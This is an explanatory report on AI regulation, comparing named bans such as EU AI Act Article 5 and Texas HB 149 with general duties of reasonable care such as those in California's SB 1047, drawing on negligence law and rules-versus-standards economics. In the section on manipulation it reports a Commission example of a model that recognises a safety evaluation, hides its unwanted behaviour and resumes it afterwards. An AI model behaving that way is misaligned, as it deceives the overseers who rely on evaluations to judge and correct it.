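# General duties of care and lists of banned uses in AI law

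## What lists of bans and general duties are

Legislatures have two main ways to restrict what companies and public bodies do with artificial intelligence. They can ban particular uses by name, or they can require developers to take care that their systems do not cause harm, without specifying which acts count as careless. A statute can do both.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans social scoring by name. The ban applies only if several conditions all hold, and a lawyer can check them one at a time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, drawing on official guidelines, begins with the requirements that someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and that the system's purpose is to evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal traits. The scoring must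 also lead to certain kinds of bad treatment, such as treatment out of proportion to what the person did.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed a general duty rather than a list of banned product features. Developers of the largest models would have had to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably grave harm. Each developer would have had to decide what a careful company in its position would do, and a court might later have disagreed.

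### Lists, duties, rules and standards

A *closed list* is a set of banned uses named in a statute that can be extended only by amending the statute. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is a closed list. To ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, the EU's Parliament and Council had to pass an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That regulation also restates which articles of the Act let the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopt supplementary legislation of its own. They include Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to the Act's list of "high-risk" systems (lawful, but subject to extra requirements), but not Article 5.

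A *general duty* is an obligation that a statute defines by an aim or a standard, such as taking reasonable care, so it covers conduct the statute does not name. It may still be limited to certain harms. SB 1047, for example, would have covered any careless act by a developer, but only if the act risked a very grave kind of harm.

Lawyers also distinguish *rules*, which fix in advance what the law forbids, from *standards*, which leave a regulator or court to decide it case by case. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the American legal economist Louis Kaplow, gives the usual example. A law can forbid driving above 55 miles an hour on expressways, or it can forbid driving there at an excessive speed. Either way, somebody has to work out what speed is dangerous. The legislature does this once, in advance, when it sets a rule, but a standard leaves a court to do it afterwards for each driver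 who comes before it.

Closed lists are roughly rules and general duties are roughly standards, but an item on a closed list can contain a standard. The new ban on intimate images, for example, covers some systems that nobody built to make them, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". What is adequate depends on the state of the art and on the particular system. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from a German federal regulator, describes the whole of Article 5 as requiring a case-by-case assessment. A general duty can also become more like a rule, when a regulator or an industry code sets out fairly specific steps for meeting it. Whether a statute names the conduct is therefore a separate matter from how much it settles in advance.

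### Duty of care in negligence law

General duties in AI bills use terms from negligence, the branch of private law under which people recover compensation for careless injury. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. The duty is the obligation to be careful towards her. The defendant meets it by taking *reasonable care*, which is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

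In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the British case that law students read first, May Donoghue alleged that she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with the seller or the manufacturer. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who will foreseeably consume its product, so her claim could go ahead without a list of things banned from bottles.

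A trade's usual practice is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an American case, also from 1932, about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost for lack of one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend skipping a cheap and useful safety test by pointing out that its competitors skip it too.

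Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat opinion, later turned the comparison into an inequality, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a failure would do $1 billion of damage and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. Then P × L is $100,000, and a developer who declines to spend $50,000 on a measure that would remove the risk has been careless. With losses this large, even very small probabilities justify real spending. The trouble is that nobody has an agreed figure for P where the accident is an AI catastrophe, so the formula gives the form of a court's reasoning and not much help with the result.

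Negligence and statutory duties differ in when they can be enforced, which matters a great deal for mass-casualty harm. People can normally sue for negligence only after damage has occurred, whereas a statute can let a regulator enforce the same standard of care before anybody is hurt.

European readers may know "duty of care" in another sense. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice uses it for an "information-related concept of decision-making accountability", which is roughly an official's obligation to gather and weigh the facts before deciding. The negligence sense is the one that matters for AI statutes, and the definition in the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU abandoned in early 2025, was much closer to it. The proposal defined a duty of care as a standard of conduct that the law requires to avoid damage to protected interests such as life, property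 and fundamental rights.

### Whatever is not forbidden is allowed

Closed lists matter in large part because of an old maxim that whatever the law does not forbid is allowed. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that subjects may act or refrain as they choose where the sovereign has made no rule. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 made the maxim a constitutional guarantee by stating that nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid.

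An English case shows what the maxim does when technology has moved ahead of the statute book. In *Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979), an antiques dealer objected that the police had tapped his telephone. No statute authorised tapping. But no law made it unlawful either, and the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, held that the police had therefore been free to do it. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the dealer's privacy in 1984, and Parliament legislated the following year. (English courts have since been much less willing to extend the maxim to public bodies, which generally need a positive legal basis for what they do. For private companies it holds.)

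A statute's *residual permission* is the freedom to do whatever the statute neither bans nor subjects to a duty. Other laws may still forbid the same conduct. Before the EU added its ban on AI-made intimate images, selling a "nudification" app fell within the residual permission of Article 5, but it might still have been a crime under national law. The EU acknowledges this overlap in the preamble to the 2026 amendments, which leaves open prosecution under other law.

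The maxim conceals an ambiguity, which legal philosophers have worked out with some care. Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish logician, argued in *Norm and Action* (1963) that "permitted" has two meanings. An act is *weakly* permitted if no norm forbids it. It is *strongly* permitted if a lawmaker has considered it and decided to allow it. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two legal theorists working in Argentina, made the distinction formal in *Normative Systems* (1971). Take a set of norms S and an act A:

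- A is weakly permitted if no prohibition of A follows from S.
- A is strongly permitted if a permission of A follows from S.

On the weak reading, the maxim means "if S does not forbid A, then S does not forbid A", which is true but trivial. On the strong reading, it means "if S does not forbid A, then S contains a permission for A", which is a substantial claim and is false of any legal system with gaps. So a company that defends an unlisted use by saying "the Act permits this" may have mistaken the trivial claim for the substantial one.

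The AI Act contains both strong permissions and limits on bans that can look like permissions. Its new Article 4a is a strong permission. It provides that developers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process" sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias and where they meet a series of safeguards. Recital 31, the passage on social scoring in the Act's preamble, only limits a ban. It provides that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose. An ordinary credit check, for example, falls outside the ban, but whether it is lawful depends on other legislation.

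A general duty affects these two kinds of permission differently. Adding a duty of reasonable care to S makes every careless act that was only weakly permitted unlawful, whether or not anyone had thought of it. The strong permissions remain, because adding a norm to S does not remove any permission that already follows from S. If the new duty and an old permission cover the same act, they conflict, and courts have to resolve the conflict with priority rules, commonly by preferring the more specific provision.

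Permission to do something, however, is seldom permission to do it carelessly. A driving licence is a strong permission to drive, but a licensed driver who runs somebody over through inattention is still liable. Similarly, a company that relies on Article 4a may process the data, but the article does not excuse it from taking care in whatever else it does with the resulting model. How much an express permission protects its holder therefore depends on how precisely the drafter has described the permitted act.

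### Which of the laws are in force

Six instruments supply most of the worked material on lists and duties in AI law. Their positions on 4 December 2026 are as follows.

| Instrument | Main technique | Status | Dates | Open duty now in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Duty of reasonable care | Never became law | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers publish and follow their own safety plans | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | No |
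| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety plans and reporting | Enacted; main duties not yet applicable | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; main duties from 1 January 2027 | No |
| HB 149 (Texas) | Closed list | In force | Signed 22 June 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | No |
| Article 5, EU AI Act | Closed list | In force | Original bans from 2 February 2025; two further bans from 2 December 2026 | No |
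| Article 55, EU AI Act | General duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk | In force | Duty from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |

The dates for Article 5 are in the amending regulation, and those for Article 55 are in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For New York, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators passed the bill in June 2025 and that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with significant changes. She did so under a state procedure in which the governor negotiates "chapter amendments" with the bill's sponsor and legislative leaders. The legislative tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* lists the amending bill as chapter 96, signed on 27 March 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the start date as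 1 January 2027. These are secondary accounts, so a drafter should check the New York dates, like those for California and Texas, against each state's own records.

Accounts of the New York amendments also differ. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports new registration and reporting requirements, while AI Law Wiki describes a narrower class of covered developers and lower penalties. Both can be right. The change that matters most for this report is that the amendments removed the Act's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest thing it had to a general duty.

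Article 55 is therefore the only one of the six that contains an open duty now in force. American developers still have general duties under the common law of negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. That seems a plausible reading of the older negligence cases, but legal force of this kind is much weaker than a statutory duty, because a claimant normally has to be injured first.

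Article 55 is limited too, because it binds only providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which is large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. A small company that sells a harmful app built on somebody else's model will usually be outside the duty, even if it is careless.

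A general duty also has to be enforced. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now demand information and access to the model from a provider that falls short, require it to mitigate risks, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn. The same page calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A careless provider may therefore be in breach for some time without any public decision saying so. For anyone drafting a statute, the questions are whether a general duty legally covers a harmful use that is on no list, and whether anyone will enforce it.

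## Choosing which uses to ban by name

A use of AI belongs on a closed list if it passes three tests. The drafter can describe it in advance, precisely enough for a company to tell whether its own product is covered. It recurs often enough to justify the work of writing a ban. And no safeguard would make it acceptable, since otherwise the statute could require the safeguard and allow the use.

In the EU's judgement, building a facial recognition database by copying faces indiscriminately from the internet passes all three tests. Software that helps doctors read scans is common and easy to describe, but testing and supervision can make it safe enough to use, so a ban would be inappropriate. A model that finds a new way around its developer's controls fails the description test, because lawmakers cannot describe the method in advance.

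The safeguard test is the most demanding for a legislature. García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, describes Article 5 as an irrebuttable presumption. The EU's lawmakers decided in advance, for every case, that the practices they had defined have no use compatible with fundamental rights. They often made that decision easier by narrowing the definition. For example, they banned emotion recognition at work and in schools (except for medical and safety purposes), but classified it as only "high-risk" elsewhere.

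### When a rule is worth writing

The recurrence test comes from economics. In Kaplow's model, a rule takes more work to write than a standard because the legislature does the research first. With a standard, everyone who applies it has to repeat some of the research.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $200,000 a case. For *n* cases the totals are:

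- rule: $10,000,000 + $10,000 × *n*
- standard: $1,000,000 + $200,000 × *n*

The rule costs $9 million more at the start but saves $190,000 in each case, so it is cheaper overall from the 48th case on.

| Cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10.05 million | $2 million |
| 47 | $10.47 million | $10.4 million |
| 48 | $10.48 million | $10.6 million |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $201 million |

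The "cases" here include a company paying for legal advice before it launches a product, as well as lawsuits, because Kaplow also counted the cost to private parties of finding out what the law requires. By that count, 48 cases is not many for something as common as hiring software, and it may not be many for the most capable models either. If five developers each released three major models a year, and each release needed its own legal assessment, the total would pass 48 in the fourth year. The difficulty of saying what the rules should contain is therefore a bigger obstacle to detailed rules for catastrophic risk than the small number of cases.

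Precedent can make a standard cheaper to apply, because once courts have decided a few cases, later parties can rely on those decisions. If the cost per case fell from $200,000 to $50,000 after the tenth case, the rule would become cheaper overall only from the 188th. Frequent rewriting also counts against a rule, and rules on AI may need it because the products change quickly.

Rules do not necessarily miss more cases than standards do. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour as a separate question from when somebody supplies the detail. A long rule can make finer distinctions than a court applying a vague standard in a hurry. If a ban misses a foreseeable variant, the drafter can add it.

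But even a detailed list will miss uses that nobody has thought of, and the figures above leave out the harm such uses might do. If one unlisted use caused $30 million of damage that a broader standard would have prevented, the loss would cancel out everything the rule had saved over its first 205 cases. It makes economic sense to name a use that recurs, but that is no reason to leave other uses without a general duty of care.

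### The eight original bans

Article 5, as the EU enacted it in 2024, contains eight bans. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification by police. García Majado recounts that the European Parliament's amendments led to the other four. The table lists each ban with one example of conduct it does not cover, though other laws may forbid some of that conduct.

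| Article 5(1) | Banned practice | Example outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulation or deception that causes significant harm | A hidden technique that is unlikely to do significant harm |
| (b) | Harmful exploitation of age, disability or a social or economic situation | Exploiting ordinary loneliness (though the ban on manipulation may apply) |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Passengers' ratings of a driver |
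| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality | Predicting burglaries by district |
| (e) | Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Scraping voice samples |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Inferring travellers' emotions at a border |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | Labelling a lawfully acquired biometric dataset |
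| (h) | Live biometric identification by police in public spaces | Live identification by a shop for its own purposes |

Each ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) say that authorities should read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the bans are interpreted.

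A ban is hard to enforce when a regulator must prove several conditions, even if each one is reasonable. If the regulator has an 80% chance of proving each of four conditions, and the chances are independent, it will prove all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

### Manipulation that causes significant harm

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if somebody places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. None of the Act applies to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, or to research before release.

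The ban applies only if the system also uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring a human to have intended the manipulation. The ban can apply even if a model learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they got better ratings from the people who scored its answers. One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise a safety evaluation, stops its unwanted behaviour and resumes once the evaluation ends. The ban does not normally cover a chatbot that merely makes things up, especially if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

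The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban does not cover open persuasion or most personalised advertising. It also does not cover a language-learning app that uses subliminal cues, if the app does so transparently and its users freely consent.

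Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but bruises are normally too minor to qualify. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

The Commission's two examples of companion apps show how much depends on this last condition. An app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide, may fall under the ban. An app whose humanlike design keeps users more engaged falls outside it if the app does not otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The two could run on the same model and look similar on a phone, so a regulator may have to forecast their effect on users' mental health to tell them apart.

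To judge whether harm was reasonably likely, the Commission considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what the company did to prevent it, much as a court would in a negligence case. Safeguards can therefore take a system out of the ban, so manipulation does not really pass the safeguard test. A drafter could have put it under a duty of care instead. Keeping manipulation on the list brings heavier fines but gives the company little of the certainty that a list is supposed to provide.

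### Crime prediction based solely on profiling

Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity.

The European Parliament had proposed a much broader ban. Its amendment, which García Majado quotes, would have covered predictions about groups as well as individuals, administrative as well as criminal offences, and profiling that drew on a person's location or past criminal behaviour. It did not contain the word "solely". Several member states already used predictive policing tools, and the final text was much weaker.

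The consequences are visible in the European Commission's examples. If police predict terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, the ban probably applies. These cases fall outside it:

- A city maps where burglaries are likely, since the prediction concerns places. If the police then use the score of a district to profile someone who lives there, the ban may apply after all.
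- A tax authority predicts fraud by companies, because the ban protects only human beings. Sole traders are a borderline case.
- A public authority predicts petty traffic offences, which are administrative in many countries.
- A bank looks for financial irregularities to protect its own business, without trying to predict that a customer will commit a particular crime.

The ban covers assessments based "solely" on profiling, and its scope depends mostly on that word. The Commission requires any other element in the assessment to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force could not escape the ban by adding one irrelevant fact to the profile. But a system that relies heavily on profiling and also uses solid evidence of past conduct may well be lawful under Article 5. In one example from the guidelines, a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial uses a tool trained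 on criminal histories together with age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. The Commission puts this outside the ban because the tool only supports her own assessment.

García Majado doubts that human involvement is much of a safeguard. The Act leaves unclear how many people must take part and what they have to do, and people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation. The Commission answers that police systems of this kind are high-risk, so trained staff with real authority must oversee them. This requirement is substantial on paper, but it also means that the Act relies on human oversight as a safeguard for a practice it comes close to banning.

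García Majado classes this ban as "absolute", meaning that it applies regardless of the system's effects, unlike the conditional ban on manipulation. The label seems too strong, because a ban that doesn't depend on effects can still have so many conditions that a developer can avoid it in several ways.

None of these readings had been tested in practice by early 2026, a year after the bans took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had yet announced any enforcement action under them.

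### Reviewing and extending the list

A closed list of bans needs updating, so Article 112 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether to amend it. The Commission's original proposal required a review only of the high-risk list, and Parliament extended the review to the bans. The Commission may recommend adding a ban, or lifting one if technical progress has removed the reason for it.

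The Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The article reports on a letter from 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, calling for a ban on AI apps that generate nude images of real people. Grok, the AI model on the social network X, had been producing intimate images without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material.

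The missed review does not fully explain the gap. Apps of this kind had existed since at least 2019, when one called DeepNude became notorious, so lawmakers in 2024 knew that the use recurred and could have described it. A review might have prompted them to look again, but Article 112 only obliges the Commission to make an assessment, and a late assessment has no automatic consequence.

Even if the review had been on time, it would not have changed the list, because the Commission can add high-risk uses by itself but not bans. It would have had to propose an amending law. Lawmakers added this ban to a bill amending the AI Act that was already in progress, but drafters cannot count on a suitable bill being available.

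García Majado would have preferred to let the Commission change the list together with other bodies, because the ordinary legislative procedure is slow and people have less protection in the meantime. But the EU's treaties may not permit this, because they allow legislatures to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. Deciding which uses of AI to ban seems essential, particularly when violations carry fines of up to 7% of turnover. A legislature elsewhere could compromise, for example by letting the regulator impose temporary bans that lapse after a year unless the legislature confirms them.

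### How Texas replaced a duty with a list

Texas considered both a general duty of care and a list of banned uses within six months. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the state's House of Representatives, filed HB 1709. The bill would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This general duty covered only one kind of harm. The bill would also have required deployers to carry out impact assessments and banned a list of uses, several of which resembled those banned by Article 5.

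Business groups and free-market think tanks objected that this was European regulation brought to Texas. In March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, which became law that June. The duty of reasonable care had gone, along with the high-risk category and the impact assessments. What remained was mainly a short list of bans. For private companies they cover developing or deploying an AI system:

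- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime
- with the sole intent of infringing someone's constitutional rights
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class
- with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes

A few other bans, including the one on social scoring, apply only to government bodies. HB 1709 would have banned social scoring by anyone, as well as systems that infer people's emotions without their consent. Its ban on manipulation, like the EU's, would have covered a system's effects as well as its objectives.

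Suppose a company sells software for sorting job applications. Because of a flaw in its training data, the software rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones, and the company never checked for this. The company would have struggled to argue under HB 1709 that it had taken reasonable care, because the problem is well known and testing for it costs little. But it has not violated HB 149 unless it intended to discriminate. Under that statute, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, is not enough by itself to show intent.

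A list of intentional wrongs does not regulate carelessness, and careless developers are probably much more common than malicious ones. A "sole intent" requirement is narrower still because, like "solely" in Article 5, it lets anyone with a plausible second purpose avoid the ban. Supporters of the change can fairly point out that anti-discrimination law still applies to employers, and that a company acting in good faith now knows what the law forbids.

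### Whether a list approves what it leaves out

Some critics of Article 5 complain instead that a list of bans lends respectability to uses that fall just outside it. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, said that the law had for the first time in the EU "taken steps to legalise" live public facial recognition. She was criticising Article 5's own ban, which forbids the police to use the technology except for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes.

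García Majado makes a similar point, crediting Nathalie Smuha and colleagues at the University of Birmingham, among others. She thinks this part of Article 5 reads more like detailed regulation of live identification than a prohibition. She also finds the boundaries of other bans hard to justify. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education: the technology's unreliability and the imbalance of power in those settings. But the technology is no more reliable at a border post, where the imbalance is greater. Parliament tried and failed to extend the ban to borders and policing.

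The complaint relies on the inference that because the legislature went through the unacceptable uses and did not list this one, it must find this one acceptable. The strength of that inference depends on why the use is missing. If lawmakers debated a ban and rejected it, as with emotion recognition at borders, a company can fairly claim that they chose not to forbid the practice. If nobody thought of the use, its absence is not evidence of what lawmakers would have wanted, though a company's lawyer will be tempted to argue that it is.

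Defenders of the list can reasonably reply that, under Article 5(8), its bans do not affect other EU prohibitions. García Majado gives the example of Mercadona, a Spanish supermarket chain that used facial recognition to keep out people under restraining orders who had been convicted of offences against its staff or property. Article 5 would not have stopped this, because it bans live identification only when used for law enforcement. But Spain's data protection authority penalised the company under the EU's general data protection law. The exceptions for the police are also limited, because according to the European Commission, a member state must pass its own law before its police can rely on them.

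But the reply works only where some other law applies, and data protection law does little about a system whose danger does not come from its handling of personal data. The reply also does not fully answer Jakubowska's objection, which was partly political. Before the AI Act, a government that wanted live facial recognition had to make the case for it from scratch. Now it can present its bill as using an option that EU law provides.

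In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse tested whether ordinary people follow the conventions that judges use to interpret statutes. They gave hypothetical rules to about 4,500 people in the United States, and to a sample of law students, and asked how the rules applied to particular situations. When a list ends in a general phrase, such as "cars, trucks and other vehicles", judges often limit that phrase to things similar to the named items, and the participants tended to do so too. The study also found that people read rules less literally than many judges assume.

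The way ordinary readers interpret lists both helps and hinders a drafter. They look for a list's purpose, so they may not think a use that is obviously similar to a banned one is allowed just because the list doesn't name it. But they are also likely to read a catch-all clause as covering only uses much like those listed before it.

The experiments cannot show what companies do. The participants had no products to sell or lawyers to pay, whereas a company reads a statute looking for a way to carry on with its plans. The participants also answered questions about what a rule covers, and someone may correctly say that a rule does not forbid a practice while still thinking the practice wrong. To find out whether a list encourages near misses, researchers would have to track what companies launch before and after a ban, and compare products just outside the ban with products well outside it.

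### Redesigning around a ban

How companies respond to precise rules is better documented in finance. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied what they called creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. British companies in the 1980s had to include their subsidiaries' debts in the group accounts, and the statute defined a subsidiary by share ownership and control over the composition of the board. A parent company could therefore set up a business in which it held exactly half the shares and appointed half the directors, but give its own directors more votes. The parent then controlled the business, but because the business was not legally a subsidiary, its debts did not appear in the group accounts.

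The same approach would work on parts of Article 5. A vendor of crime-prediction software could add a few facts about past conduct so that the profile is no longer the sole basis for its predictions. An employer could buy a system that reports "low engagement" instead of "boredom" and deny that the system infers emotions. Some changes would achieve the ban's purpose, for example if the police started requiring real evidence before they consult a risk score. The worry is about changes that alter the legal description without reducing the harm.

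The EU's ban on scraping faces applies only to untargeted collection, so a company might build its database one group of people at a time and call each round targeted. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats this as untargeted scraping if the end result is functionally the same. That reading is sensible, but it relies on the ban's purpose and is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly. A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover would quote that advice to the court. Drafters who want the purposive reading should write it into the statute, with a clause that extends each ban to any arrangement with substantially the same function and effect.

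McBarnet and Whelan did not think broad principles would stop companies from getting around the law. Companies under a vague obligation press for guidance on what it means, which is fair because they may be penalized for guessing wrong. Regulators respond with examples, thresholds and clearances. Each makes the obligation easier to follow but also gives the next company something definite to design around.

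## Writing a duty of reasonable care

A general duty can cover conduct that no list describes, but its drafters must still decide who owes it, which harms it covers, what standard of care it sets, when it begins, and who may enforce it. Any of these choices can narrow the duty. A bill that requires developers to take reasonable care may apply to only a handful of companies and a few kinds of disaster, and allow fines only after a disaster has happened.

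SB 1047 is the best American draft to study because its author, state senator Scott Wiener, repeatedly rewrote it while the companies it would have applied to argued over the wording. Both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at the end of August 2024.

### Who would have owed the duty, and when

SB 1047 would have bound the developer of a "covered model", which until 2027 meant one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would also have counted as a developer, but only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Companies that only built products on a covered model would have owed no duty of care. Operators of big computing clusters would have had separate obligations that were more like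 rules, such as finding out who their customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model.

From 2027, a state agency was to revise the computing thresholds every year. It could not change the cost thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation, so it could not have extended the duty to a model that fell below them, however dangerous it was.

Developers also had to take care over "derivatives" of their models, but the definition of that term seems to have been badly drafted. It included unmodified copies and copies changed without fine-tuning, but it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy that a stranger fine-tunes for a few thousand dollars to remove the safeguards, which is the case that worried many of the bill's supporters. A court could probably still have applied the duty to the original developer,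 because the duty extended to harms that the original model "materially enabled", but a drafter shouldn't have to rely on that.

The duty required the developer to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol before training began. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, even inside the company, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Afterwards, it had to review its procedures every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The early start matters because a company may use a model internally for months before launch, and a thief can copy it at any point during that time.

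The Act would have exposed developers to penalties under an open standard for a year before the state's first guidance on what the duty required was due. Under California's default rule, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. Civil penalties would have applied to violations from January 2026, but the guidance was not due until January 2027.

### A short list of harms with an open end

The duty was general about conduct and selective about harm. It covered only "critical harms", which the California Legislature defined as:

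- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a serious crime
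- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity"

The last item is a catch-all. Suppose a small group uses a model to work out how to derail passenger trains by tampering with the track, and hundreds of people die. Nobody used one of the named kinds of weapon or attacked a computer, and humans directed the whole attack, so only the fourth item applies.

Judges and ordinary readers tend to limit a catch-all phrase at the end of a list to things that resemble the listed items. The California drafters left less room for dispute by specifying how an unnamed harm had to resemble the named ones. It had to be as severe and had to threaten public safety and security, but it did not have to come about in a similar way. A drafter who writes only "and other similar harms" leaves the court to decide how they must be similar.

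Many harms still fell outside the bill. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants does not harm public safety this severely, and neither does an app that makes fake nude images of classmates, however many people use it. A market crash that wipes out savings might be severe enough, but a court would have to decide whether it threatens "public safety and security". The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A developer would not have breached the duty if its model repeated a chemistry textbook, but might have if the model found the mistake in a failed synthesis.

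### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The bill Wiener introduced in February 2024 came close to requiring proof of safety. To avoid its heavier obligations, a developer had to certify that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, with a margin for error. By the summer, the bill instead required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but did not otherwise define the term.

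In August, after Anthropic and others had asked for changes, the Assembly's appropriations committee replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The same amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury and most of the Attorney General's power to seek fines before any harm had occurred.

Reasonable assurance concerns what the developer can show about the model, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence that accounts are free of serious error. A company that has run every known test and still can't tell whether its model would help someone make a pathogen has probably taken reasonable care, but it can hardly give reasonable assurance. The amendment therefore moved the burden of scientific ignorance from the developer to everyone else.

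Reasonable care also had a body of precedent, which was the reason Wiener gave for accepting the change. Courts have applied the standard to surgeons, railways and manufacturers for well over a century, but they had never had to decide what "reasonable assurance" about an AI model means.

The final text nevertheless kept section 22603(c), which forbade a developer to release a covered model, or to use it beyond training and evaluation, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because the provision contains no reference to the developer's knowledge or care, a company that tested its model diligently but missed a serious danger would, on a literal reading, have complied with the duty of care and still broken the release ban. A court might have softened this by holding that a risk is not unreasonable if nobody could have found it. Drafters should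 make clear which result they want, for example by adding "that the developer knew of or would have discovered by taking reasonable care".

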